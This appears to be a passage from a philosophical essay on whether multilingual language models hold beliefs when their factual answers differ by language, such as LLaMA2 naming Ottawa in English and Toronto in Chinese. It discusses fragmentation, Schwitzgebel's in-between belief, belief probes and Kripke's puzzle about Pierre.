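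This suggests a table with fewer rows and a more general rule that a model can best use what it learned from text in the same script as the question. The rule predicts answers about untested facts. But this evidence is observational, and Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that names may be harder to translate between scripts. In another experiment, they started the model's reasoning with the name of the question's main subject in its source language. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. Unfamiliar versions of names therefore seem to explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

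Script can't explain everything either. *NaijaFacts* also includes questions about Britain and the United States. When these were asked in the four Nigerian languages, which normally use the Latin alphabet as English does, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower than in English, a loss of about two thirds of their accuracy. Perhaps these two models understood the questions less well. Scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 changed by between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 3. On these facts, a single row for all five languages would describe the two stronger models fairly well, while the weaker ones need at least two rows.

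The difference between the answers in two languages also depends on the topic. In Manev's measurements, the average difference ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It varied more between topics, and was about three times as large for occupations as for capitals. This doesn't necessarily require more rows, because a row can contain information about some topics and not others. The Bulgarian and Korean rows might agree on nearly all capitals and differ on many occupations.

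Dividing the rows by wording seems too fine, at least for recent models. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the source text with more natural ones and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. But they compared overall performance, so models could still have gained some correct answers and lost others when the wording changed. Time to reason should have its own rows, because it let models optimized for reasoning recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

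A good table for a current model might divide conditions by script and by whether the model can reason before answering, with separate rows for languages it reads poorly. "Asked in Chinese" is a convenient label for LLaMA2's row, but the conditions may not divide exactly between Chinese and every other language.

### What a table leaves open about the inside of the model

Access tables do not describe a subject's inner architecture. Elga and Rayo want to be able to assign the same table to two aliens with completely different brains. In a comparison they borrow, a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the bookseller has it in stock or prints it on demand. Likewise, information counts as accessible if the subject can use it at once, whether or not it was stored in that form.

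Three different models could therefore have the same table. One recalls "Ottawa" but can't convert it into Chinese, another never recalls it from a Chinese question, and a third has "Ottawa" in an English compartment and nothing about the capital in a Chinese one. The table alone can't show that a model has one body of information. For that, we need evidence from inside the model or a change in conditions that brings out the missing answer.

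Some of the earlier experiments provide this evidence. Lu and colleagues recovered right answers by adding the same vector to a model's internal state for every question, and switching off a few experts removed some answers in every language. The teaching experiments support the idea less well. Oji and colleagues found that most facts their model had learned in English stayed unavailable in Persian. Those facts may be in the weights, but if no request in Persian ever brings them out, "one body of information that Persian reaches only in part" is hard to distinguish from "information the model can use only in English".

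### From a table to a belief

We still need a rule for deciding what a subject with a given table believes. Elga and Rayo consider two. Under the first, which they find tempting but reject, a subject believes a proposition if the information is accessible in at least one row. Under the second, which they offer as a rule of thumb, the subject believes it if the table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with the belief. They take this notion of belief from Eric Schwitzgebel.

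Under the first rule, one English row is enough for LLaMA2 to believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. If its Chinese row listed Toronto instead, LLaMA2 would also believe that Toronto is the capital. Under the second rule, we have to consider everything that someone with the belief would typically do, such as naming the city, using it in further reasoning and correcting people who get it wrong. A model that did all this in eleven languages and failed only in Chinese would probably count as having the belief, but the rule gives no clear answer if successes and failures are evenly split.

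The second rule also leaves open how much weight each condition should have. LLaMA2 learned mostly from English text, which may be a reason to give English the most weight. But a user who writes only in Chinese will meet only the Chinese rows, so in every conversation with that user the model behaves as if Ottawa were not the capital. Elga and Rayo say that the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for a simple principle, and it may be messier when the conditions are languages.

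Calderon and colleagues use a rule like Elga and Rayo's first and another stricter than their second. They count a fact as "encoded" if more than half of a model's gradable answers are right in at least one of two tasks that supply the surrounding text. They count it as "known" only if more than half are right for each of four questions, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without time to reason they failed the stricter test on about a quarter to a third. The two rules therefore give different results for a large share of the facts, even when the language stays the same.

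### Norby's objection

Norby argues that talk of fragments explains nothing. He discusses a man called Magellan, whose three beliefs about the directions of two streets conflict much as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton did. Norby's argument has three parts.

He argues first that fragments match no real division in the mind. Whether a person retrieves a memory depends partly on how recently they used it and whether there is a suitable cue. You may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until you see the letters "Sal". A cue can also bring back some memories from a system but not others. Psychologists have evidence that people store knowledge about animals separately from knowledge about tools. Suppose that someone believes octopuses have eight legs and aren't arachnids, but also believes that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring only the first two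 beliefs to mind. We would then have to assign the third to a different fragment, even though all three belong to the animal system.

Models respond to cues too. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random tokens lowered accuracy. On a second test, in seven languages, the cue improved every model's accuracy in every language. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model gained 20.3 points in English, 15.2 in Arabic and 12.7 in Chinese.

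Supplying the first token of the correct answer reveals part of that answer, so a corrected error does not always show that the model had the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that were equally probable and began the same type of answer. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. This is reasonable evidence that access to a fact varies with the cue even within one language. If so, dividing the model's information into an English and a Chinese fragment accounts for only some of the variation.

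The second part of Norby's argument concerns the law that is supposed to connect fragments with behaviour. It runs as follows:

1. If you believe *p*, then whenever the fragment containing *p* is active, you are disposed to act as if *p* is true.
2. For a fragment to be active is just for its beliefs to guide what you do.
3. If a belief guides what you do, you are disposed to act as if it is true.
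4. So the law amounts to this: whenever you are disposed to act as if *p* is true, you are disposed to act as if *p* is true.

We could avoid this by finding out when people use each belief and putting those conditions into the law. But Norby replies that those findings would then be the whole explanation, and we could drop the fragments.

Norby's third point is against a weaker claim that a defender might make instead, that someone who believes *p* will act as if *p* is true in some circumstances. This is also true of states that aren't beliefs. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you don't correct them because you don't want to interrupt. In that conversation you act as if the tooth is gold. Philosophers call this acceptance, and the weaker claim can't distinguish it from belief. The traditional view can, because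 on that view a belief should show in a wide range of circumstances, but it can't explain Magellan.

### Does the objection apply to a language model?

Software can detect that a prompt is in Chinese before a language model answers, so we can identify the condition without looking at the answer. The claim "When the question is in Chinese, LLaMA2 acts as if Toronto is the capital" is therefore not trivial, and repeated tests could show that it is false.

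This answers the charge of circularity but not Norby's reply to it. If we already know that LLaMA2 says "Toronto" when asked in Chinese, a row of information adds something only if one entry predicts many kinds of behaviour. For example, if the model's Chinese row contains the information that Toronto is the capital, the model should also reject "Ottawa is the capital" in Chinese and place the capital on a Great Lake. If it passed many such tests, the entry would be a compact explanation of its answers. If it said "Toronto" but answered the other questions correctly, we would do better to record a single wrong answer.

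Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, raises the same worry more sympathetically. Some pairing of information and situations will always match what a subject does, so he asks what extra constraints would keep an access table from being a "complicated redescription" of behaviour. One option he discusses in his chapter is to require the fragments to match how the subject actually represents information.

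Researchers can check whether the rows correspond to parts of an open-weight model. So far they have found mechanisms that explain some failures of access, but no single division that explains them all. A Chinese row may lack one fact because the last layers fail to convert it, another because the model doesn't recall it, and a third because the model never learned it. Norby's first point therefore has some force against anyone who treats "the Chinese fragment" as a part of the model. It has less force against Elga and Rayo, who never claimed that rows correspond to parts.

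The problem of acceptance is, if anything, worse for models than for people, because models readily play roles. In Manev's experiments, telling a model to take the perspective of a typical person from another country strongly changed its answers. If information in one row were enough for belief, a model would believe whatever it said in character. Elga and Rayo's second rule avoids this in most cases, because a role usually covers few situations.

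A language covers many more situations than a typical role, but a model could still treat Chinese as a cue to answer as Chinese text usually does. Researchers could test this by telling the model in Chinese to ignore what people commonly say and give the correct answer. Someone who is only pretending to accept that a tooth is gold will say it isn't when asked whether it really is. If the model switched to "Ottawa", its earlier answer would look more like acceptance. If it stayed with "Toronto", that would count somewhat against acceptance, but a model that couldn't recall or convert "Ottawa" would also stay with "Toronto".

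### Too much information in each row

Later critics argue that access tables give subjects too much information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out an objection by Bjerring and Tang. Suppose that a formula *s*₁ obviously entails *s*₂, that *s*₂ obviously entails *s*₃, and that in some condition a person can see both steps. In the row for that condition, *s*₁ can't be more probable than *s*₂, which can't be more probable than *s*₃. The row therefore guarantees that *s*₁ entails *s*₃, although the person may not see this. By the same reasoning, a row with the rules of multiplication would contain every product, so a model that could use the rules would never get a product wrong.

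We could put the two steps in different rows, but Soysal, another critic, considers such moves ad hoc. A chess player can have the rules and the whole position in mind and still miss the winning move. Reverse questions raise a related difficulty for language models. "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" is one proposition, so it can have only one probability in a row for English. If a model can name the club when given the band, but not the band when given the club, even English needs more than one row.

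*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that limited access be explained by how a system processes its representations. It adapts an example from Stalnaker, in which a machine receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their outputs together settle whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a third component that combines them. Explaining this limit doesn't require supposing that the machine has two conflicting views of the sum. On this approach, a system has access to information for a given purpose and in a given condition if it is disposed to make its behaviour depend on that information.

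Conversion failure fits this description well. An access table lists "Ottawa" as unavailable in Chinese, and the layer-by-layer evidence explains why. We can accept both without attributing a second belief about Canada to the model.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, also calls fragmentation "a crude simplification". People can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no model of fragments that accounts for this. He thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. Retrieval may fail because the store is poorly indexed or because converting between formats is too hard. In a multilingual model, poor indexing would show up as recall failure, and difficulty converting between formats would show up as conversion failure.

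## Could the model be in between believing and not believing?

LLaMA2 answers "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese, which raises the question of what it really believes. Eric Schwitzgebel, from whom Elga and Rayo take their notion of belief, thinks such questions sometimes have no answer, even when we know everything about the subject. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), he argued that people are often in a state where it isn't quite right to say either that they believe something or that they don't.

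### Belief as a pattern

Schwitzgebel sets out the underlying view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. He will tend to say so when asked, to feel surprised if he opens the fridge and finds none, and to conclude there is beer in the house. Joe's belief involves tendencies to behave in certain ways, to have certain conscious experiences and to enter further mental states.

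Schwitzgebel calls the open-ended cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. On his view, to believe something is just to match its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Being hot-tempered, for example, consists only of having tendencies such as responding angrily to small provocations and being slow to cool off.

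The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may be too stingy to mention his beer to a thirsty guest, or the guest may ask in a language Joe doesn't understand. Schwitzgebel excuses such lapses, meaning they don't count against the belief. He gives no exact rule for which lapses to excuse, but he considers how wide a range of situations they affect and how much those situations matter. If Joe would answer as soon as the guest switched to English, we can't infer anything about what he believes from his silence.

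Conversion failure might excuse LLaMA2's error in Chinese, though ignorance of Chinese doesn't. Suppose that LLaMA2 had trouble only with writing the Chinese word for "Ottawa", and that in Chinese it still placed the capital on the Ottawa River and denied that it was Toronto. The lapse would then be narrow, like a slip of the tongue, and we could say without qualification that the model has the belief. Recall failure is harder to excuse. If the model doesn't recall the fact when the question is in Chinese, it will probably also fail to use the fact in much else that it does in Chinese.

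### Fading memories and divided reactions

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) retells an example from Schwitzgebel (2001) about an old friend called Konstantin. At university you could recall his name instantly. Twenty years later it takes some effort, though you can still pick the name from a list and perhaps correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. After another twenty years, you may need the list or a vivid story about him to recall it. It's hard to name a moment when you stop believing that he is called Konstantin.

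The best-known example is Juliet, from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). She is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when they make insightful comments than when other students do. Her bias also affects her grading, and she may know all this about herself.

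Whether we should say that Juliet believes in equality depends on why we are asking. "Yes" is a good answer if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but "no" is better if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class. To give a careful general description, we would list the ways in which she does and doesn't act like a believer, without answering yes or no. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job, and so is stable enough for playing games on a plane but not for printing a dissertation.

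LLaMA2 is more like the computer than like Juliet. Juliet's considered judgments conflict with her unguarded reactions, and some philosophers use this difference to decide what she believes. Tamar Gendler, for example, counts only the considered judgments as belief and calls the rest "alief". LLaMA2 gave both answers immediately, to a simple question, so neither is more plausibly its considered judgment. Gendler's view would be easier to apply to a model that said "Toronto" at once but "Ottawa" after reasoning in Chinese. Schwitzgebel objects that reflection and habit are too entangled in people for belief to depend on only one of them.

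Another view is that Juliet's belief shifts with the situation. Schwitzgebel replies that this leaves us unable to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. The shifting view is even less natural for a language model, because many copies of the same weights can run at once. One copy can answer in English while another answers in Chinese, so there need not be a moment when the model changes from one belief to the other.

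We could also say that Juliet believes both things, as Lewis said he held conflicting beliefs about the streets of Princeton. Schwitzgebel thinks this is confusing unless we add in which respects she has each belief, and adding that gives us the in-between description. He also argues that nobody can fully match the stereotypes for both a belief and its negation, because the two conflict. Someone who fully believes that Ottawa is the capital will say so in any language they speak well, so they can't also fully believe that the capital is Toronto.

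### Confidence and suspended judgment

In-between belief is different from being unsure. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his excuses. She is confident in some situations that he smokes and in others that he doesn't, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60% sure.

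The same difference would show up in a model's answers:

| State | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Middling confidence | "Probably Ottawa" | "Probably Ottawa" |
| Suspended judgment | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| In-between belief, in its sharpest form | "Ottawa", firmly | "Toronto", firmly |

Penalizing wrong answers more heavily would help to distinguish a model that is unsure from one that is confident of different answers in different languages. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses four, and "I don't know" scores zero. Naming a city then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above 0.8. A model that was 60% sure of Ottawa in both languages should decline to answer in either. A model that was 95% sure of Ottawa in English and 95% sure of Toronto in Chinese should answer both times.

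In milder cases, the model doesn't contradict itself. Piratla and colleagues found that a model usually favours the same answer in both languages but is less sure of it in one. No single degree of confidence describes such a model. Schwitzgebel describes forgetting his old telephone number in a similar way. He might be very confident of it or completely uncertain, depending on the prompt. A model that says "Ottawa" in English and "I don't know" in Chinese is also in between, because it has suspended judgment in only one language.

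### Belief without consciousness

Surprise and other conscious experiences are part of the stereotype, so a system without any could never match it fully. Such a model would at best be in between on every question, even if it gave the same answer in every language. To set this problem aside, Schwitzgebel introduces the notion of belief\* in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Belief\* requires only the right behaviour, together with the right kinds of thinking, described through the behaviour they lead to. In paraphrase, a language model has the belief\* that *P* if it meets five conditions:

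1. It consistently affirms *P* when someone asks it directly.
2. It frequently affirms *P*, or writes things that fit with it, when *P* bears on something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies *P*, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it.
4. When *P* and its other beliefs\* plainly imply a conclusion that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly states the conclusion or enters a state that makes it easier to state later.
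5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against *P*.

Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 generally fell short. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron, then listed the elements and concluded in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, where the models gave very stable answers and drew the right conclusions.

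That verdict is out of date, and later studies give a mixed picture. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They pressed each model for 20 turns to give up five basic facts, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain, without offering specific evidence against them. Every model failed at least once, either accepting the falsehood or suspending judgment, though some of the newer models held out longer. An earlier version of the paper reported that three newer models resisted on all five facts, so the outcome may depend on how the models are pressed.

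These failures count against the fifth condition, because pressure isn't evidence. But they don't show that the models lack the beliefs\*. Sokol and colleagues held five conversations about each fact, and counted a single lapse in the 100 replies about that fact as a failure. They were also testing for core beliefs, a stronger kind than ordinary belief, which a subject should keep even when it can't answer an argument against them. All the conversations were in English. Repeating them in other languages would show whether a model gives up the same fact more easily in some languages than in others.

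*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models aren't necessarily more consistent by its measure, though further training on code and mathematics does help. The models with that training also made more logical errors, so a model could improve on one of the five conditions and get worse on another.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate two questions that nearly every theory of belief combines: whether models represent the world internally, and whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the first, but think the second is still open. Answers that change with the language are one kind of instability, so they bear directly on the second question.

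### Applying the five conditions

LLaMA2 probably meets the first condition in English for the claim that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. It fails that condition in Chinese, at least in the one answer Wang and colleagues report. It also fails the third condition in Chinese, because answering "Toronto" amounts to denying the claim. Answering "I don't know" would have been a failure too.

The second condition concerns how the model uses the fact when it isn't asked for it directly. Someone might ask LLaMA2 in Chinese to plan a visit to Canada's parliament. If the plan had them fly to Ottawa, the model would be acting partly as if it believed that Ottawa is the capital, despite answering the direct question wrongly in Chinese. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test of this kind, which asks a model for both probabilities and decisions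 and checks whether they are consistent. Researchers could run the test separately in each language.

The "Ottawa" in LLaMA2's middle layers might count somewhat toward belief under the fourth condition, which allows for states that lead to the right text later. But on Schwitzgebel's account, it would count only if it made suitable conclusions more likely, such as that the capital lies on the Ottawa River, because the details of a system's inner workings don't in themselves make something a belief. The internal "Ottawa" didn't lead to the right name in Chinese, and we don't know whether it leads to other right conclusions.

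As for the fifth condition, a model can be stable over time and still be divided between languages. If LLaMA2 always said "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Chinese, its dispositions would be stable, as Juliet's are. So if its Chinese answer is stable and nothing excuses it, LLaMA2 is in between on Canada's capital, because it meets the conditions in English, as far as we can tell, and fails at least two of them in Chinese.

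A common fact such as the capital of France is a simpler case. If a model gets it right in every language, uses it in planning and draws the right conclusions from it, the model has the belief\* without qualification. It doesn't matter much if 20 turns of pressure can sometimes make the model waver. As Schwitzgebel notes, people aren't perfectly consistent either, so we shouldn't expect too much consistency from models.

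Suppose that a model is asked about a rare fact, the year in which the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It correctly answers 1992 in Hindi but gives various other years in every other language. It meets the first condition only in Hindi, and the second and fourth conditions add little because few conclusions depend on the year. Across all languages, the model is closer to lacking the belief\* than to having it, but someone who uses the model only in Hindi would have good reason to say that it has the belief\*.

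### Which languages count most?

To see how much depends on the choice of languages, let *m*ᵢ be how well a model matches the stereotype in language *i*, from 0 to 1, and give each language a weight *w*ᵢ so that the weights add up to 1. The overall match is

*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ.

Suppose a model fully matches the stereotype for the Ottawa belief in 49 languages and doesn't match it at all in Chinese. If all 50 languages count equally, the overall match is 0.98. If each language is instead weighted by its share of the model's users, and 60% of them write in Chinese, the same behaviour gives an overall match of 0.40.

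No set of weights is the obvious default. If we count languages equally, the result depends on how we divide them. Twenty related languages in one script would count as twenty successes, even if the model used the same information in the same way for all of them. Weighting by users reflects what most people will experience, but the weights would change whenever the company entered a new market. Weighting by training text would give English about 90% of the weight for LLaMA2 and hide the model's failure in Chinese.

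Schwitzgebel uses no such formula, and he thinks people can match a stereotype in too many ways for one number to capture. In his view, how much each disposition counts depends on the purpose of the person describing the belief. He imagines a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say she believes they landed there in 1620 if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but in other contexts we might not.

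Schwitzgebel adds that the context changes only the best description of the child's state of mind, not the state itself. Similarly, an English-speaking user can say that a model believes Ottawa is the capital, and a Chinese-speaking user can say it doesn't, without disagreeing about the facts. But a description has to serve the people who rely on it. A company that told Chinese-speaking users that its model believes Ottawa is the capital would mislead them about the answer they will get. For a mixed audience, it is better to say that the model gets the capital right in 49 languages and wrong in Chinese.

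So a denial in one language out of fifty can be a minor exception or a serious one, depending on how many users write in that language. If few do and the model is right in all the others, we can reasonably say that it has the belief\*. But if most users write in that language, saying so without qualification is misleading, even if the model is right in all the others.

### Does the account explain anything?

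In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions describe what people do without explaining it. They argue that just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, a disposition to go to the fridge leads to action only when some mental event triggers it. They think this event involves a stored representation.

In one experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use as an example, people told to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of playing cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that weren't diamonds or hearts, even though both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that people store the second instruction in a form that contains negations, so they need an extra step to check each card against it. A dispositionalist can report that people given the second instruction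 tend to be slower, but can't explain why.

Questions in two languages can ask the same thing in different forms, and a model may answer one better than the other. Saying that LLaMA2 is disposed to answer "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada describes the error without explaining it. Wang and colleagues came closer to an explanation when they found "Ottawa" in the middle layers and a wrong answer overtaking it in the last few.

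Schwitzgebel does not object to research of this kind, but he denies that it tells us what belief is. A brain structure may make people extraverted, but anyone with the same tendencies would be an extravert, whatever their brain was like. He also argues that we ask about people's beliefs because we want to know how they will act, think and feel. Suppose two friends have all the same dispositions concerning plaid dungarees, which both find hideous, but their minds work differently. We would want a word for what they have in common, and he thinks "belief" is that word.

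Both sides seem partly right. If two models answer "Toronto" in Chinese, one because of a conversion failure and the other because of a recall failure, their users need the same warning, but an engineer who wants to repair them needs to know which failure each one has. The dispositional account lets us describe LLaMA2's state, but it was never meant to explain what causes it.

Moore and Botterill argue that representationalists can explain in-between cases too, and in more detail. They think different cases have different explanations. You may still have Konstantin's name stored but find it hard to access. Schwitzgebel also describes Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend this view in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has contradictory beliefs. A representationalist can distinguish these cases, while a dispositionalist would say in both that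 the person partly matches a stereotype.

This objection is somewhat persuasive for language models, because the term "in-between belief" would cover conversion failures, recall failures and firmly stored wrong answers. But a full list of the model's dispositions, including its answers to related yes-or-no questions, would distinguish some of these cases.

The two sides also disagree less than it may seem. Schwitzgebel already accepted in 2010 that representationalists can allow for in-between cases, since a stored representation may play only part of the role of a belief. Moore and Botterill agree that there isn't always a yes-or-no answer to what someone really believes. The two sides still disagree about whether belief is the pattern of behaviour or the state that causes it.

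Moore and Botterill also doubt that most beliefs have a stereotype at all. They ask what believing that Norway's capital used to be called Christiania typically leads people to do, apart from saying so when asked. Even saying so depends on what people want, since they may prefer not to answer. They call this a "quiz-game" version of dispositionalism. Their worry applies to much of the evidence on multilingual models, which consists of answers to quiz questions. We can add tests of planning and inference for Canada's capital, but there is little to test for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti besides the answer itself. Calling the model's state "in between" in that case therefore adds little to a list of its answers.

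### Looking for the belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein take the opposite approach. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they argue that researchers should look for a model's beliefs in its internal states, because these are easier to inspect than a person's, while a model's behaviour offers less to go on. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that reads one of the model's internal states and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. In a common form, the estimate is

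1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the internal state, a list of numbers. Researchers fit the list *w* and the number *b* using statements that they know to be true or false. The list *w* can be thought of as a direction in which true statements differ from false ones.

A probe may detect something other than belief, such as whether a statement is common online. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

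- Accuracy: on facts that the model should have learned, the readings are mostly right.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically, and sentences with the same meaning get the same reading.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the states works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, so changing it changes what the model writes in the way one would expect of a belief.

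Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier probes that were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

They don't discuss translation, but their requirements extend to it. "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and its Chinese translation have the same meaning, so coherence requires a probe to give both the same reading. Uniformity requires a probe fitted on English statements to work on Chinese ones too, with the same *w* and *b*.

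The English probe could fail on Chinese statements in two ways. The internal states for Chinese might all be shifted, so that the probe classifies nearly every Chinese statement as true. A new value of *b* would fix this. Or the direction that separates true from false statements might differ. If true and false statements in Chinese differ by a distance *d* along a direction *u*, the English probe measures only *d* × (*w*·*u*), where *w* and *u* both have length 1. If *w*·*u* is 0.6, the probe measures 60% of the difference. At 0 it measures none of it, and at −1 it classifies true statements as false. Herrmann and Levinstein count even a simple reversal of direction as a different way of storing truth.

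There is reason to expect some uniformity across languages, but it can't be assumed. The shared concept space suggests that a probe could carry over from one language to another. However, the model that Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English developed similar structures for both without connecting them, so a probe for one copy might not work on the other. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that even within English, the direction for truth differs between plain and negated statements about cities.

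If a single probe did work in both languages, it could help to settle what is going on in the Canadian case. Assume that it reads "Ottawa is the capital" as true in English, and that the model says "Toronto" in Chinese:

| "Ottawa is the capital", in Chinese | "Toronto is the capital", in Chinese | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reads as true | Reads as false | The model has a consistent belief-like state but doesn't use it for its Chinese answer |
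| Reads as false | Reads as true | The model has contradictory states |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The model has no view in Chinese, and "Toronto" is a guess |

If each language needed its own probe, the comparison would be less certain, because a difference in the readings might come from the probes. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracked the truth in this piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They add that what counts as uniform depends on the tools available. If researchers found a simple rule for converting the English direction into the Chinese one, the model's representation might still count as uniform.

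Looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a yes-or-no answer either. If the internal state representing "Ottawa is the capital" guided LLaMA2's answers in English but not in Chinese, it would only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use it. The model would be in between by their standards as well as by Schwitzgebel's.

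## Is the model like a bilingual person who believes both?

The cases of Lewis, Lucille and Juliet each involve a single language. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) gives a famous example in which the trouble comes from knowing two. Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French, has heard that London is lovely, so he says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating anything into French. He now says "London is not pretty", but he still stands by what he said in French, because he doesn't realize that he lives in the city he calls "Londres".

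### How two sincere answers make a contradiction

Kripke relies on two principles that we normally take for granted when we report what other people believe:

- **Disquotation.** If a normal speaker of a language sincerely accepts a sentence after reflection, the speaker believes what the sentence says.
- **Translation.** If a sentence is true, its translation into any other language is true too.

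Together they lead to a contradiction:

1. Pierre sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie".
2. So "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French. (from 1, by disquotation)
3. So Pierre believes that London is pretty. (from 2, by translation)
4. Pierre sincerely accepts "London is not pretty".
5. So Pierre believes that London is not pretty. (from 4, by disquotation)
6. So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. (from 3 and 5)

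The conclusion seems unfair to Pierre. He could be a brilliant logician and still not find the mistake, because he lacks a piece of geographical information. In a stronger version of the argument, we contradict ourselves. Suppose that speakers who aren't reticent accept a sentence if and only if they believe what it says. Pierre doesn't accept "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty, which contradicts line 3.

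Kripke considers denying that Pierre holds one of the two beliefs, but finds no good way to do it. Pierre hasn't changed his mind about anything he said in France, so it would be odd to say he has lost his old belief. We can't easily deny him the new one either. If an electric shock wiped out his French and all his memories of France, he would be just like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories can't give him a new belief, so he must have had it already. Denying him both beliefs raises both difficulties, and Kripke offers no solution of his own.

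Kripke also rejects a way out that resembles some of the accounts of LLaMA2, which is to list the sentences Pierre accepts in each language. He agrees that such a list can describe Pierre completely, but he says we still wouldn't know from it whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. He could object in the same way to an access table, or to a list of the ways a model does and doesn't act like a believer. Schwitzgebel would reply that there may be no yes-or-no answer. The puzzle gives this reply some support, since every simple answer about Pierre leads to problems.

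### Applying the argument to a model

To apply the argument to LLaMA2, we would replace Pierre's French sentence with the model's Chinese answer that the capital of Canada is Toronto. But the disquotation principle applies only to normal speakers who answer sincerely and on reflection. Kripke includes reflection partly to exclude people who accept a sentence through a linguistic slip. A conversion failure looks much like such a slip, and LLaMA2 had to answer immediately. So the principle gives us little reason to say that LLaMA2 believes its answer. A model that reasoned at length in Chinese and still concluded "Toronto" would be a better candidate for having that belief.

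A normal speaker also uses names in the standard way, and philosophers disagree about whether a model's names refer to anything. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's view that they do, because chains of communication connect the names to the people who wrote the training text. The paper rejects this account but still holds that a model's outputs can be true or false. The argument about LLaMA2 can be made on either view.

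The comparison with Pierre also assumes that a single believer gives the answers in both languages. Nobody would question that the same man speaks French and English in Pierre's case, but this is much less clear for a model.

### Two ways of thinking of one city

A natural reply to Kripke is that Pierre thinks of London in two ways. The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege, who held that two names for one thing can differ in sense. In *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, Olsson (2015) gives the example that "Londres" might mean the town Pierre read about in a geography book, and "London" the town where he lives. His two beliefs are then consistent, though he is wrong to think they concern different towns. Graeme Forbes defended a Fregean reply in 1994. According to the abstract in the Logic Museum's bibliography, he thinks the puzzle is only about how other people should report a confused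 person's beliefs.

Kripke answers that Pierre could associate exactly the same facts with both names. If he learned "Platon" in France and "Plato" in England, each as the name of a major Greek philosopher, he could still take them for two men. Even if he knew in both languages that London is the capital of England, he might think that "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries.

A model can be in the same position. Gaber and colleagues trained a model that had similar structures for two copies of English but still did not connect the matching words.

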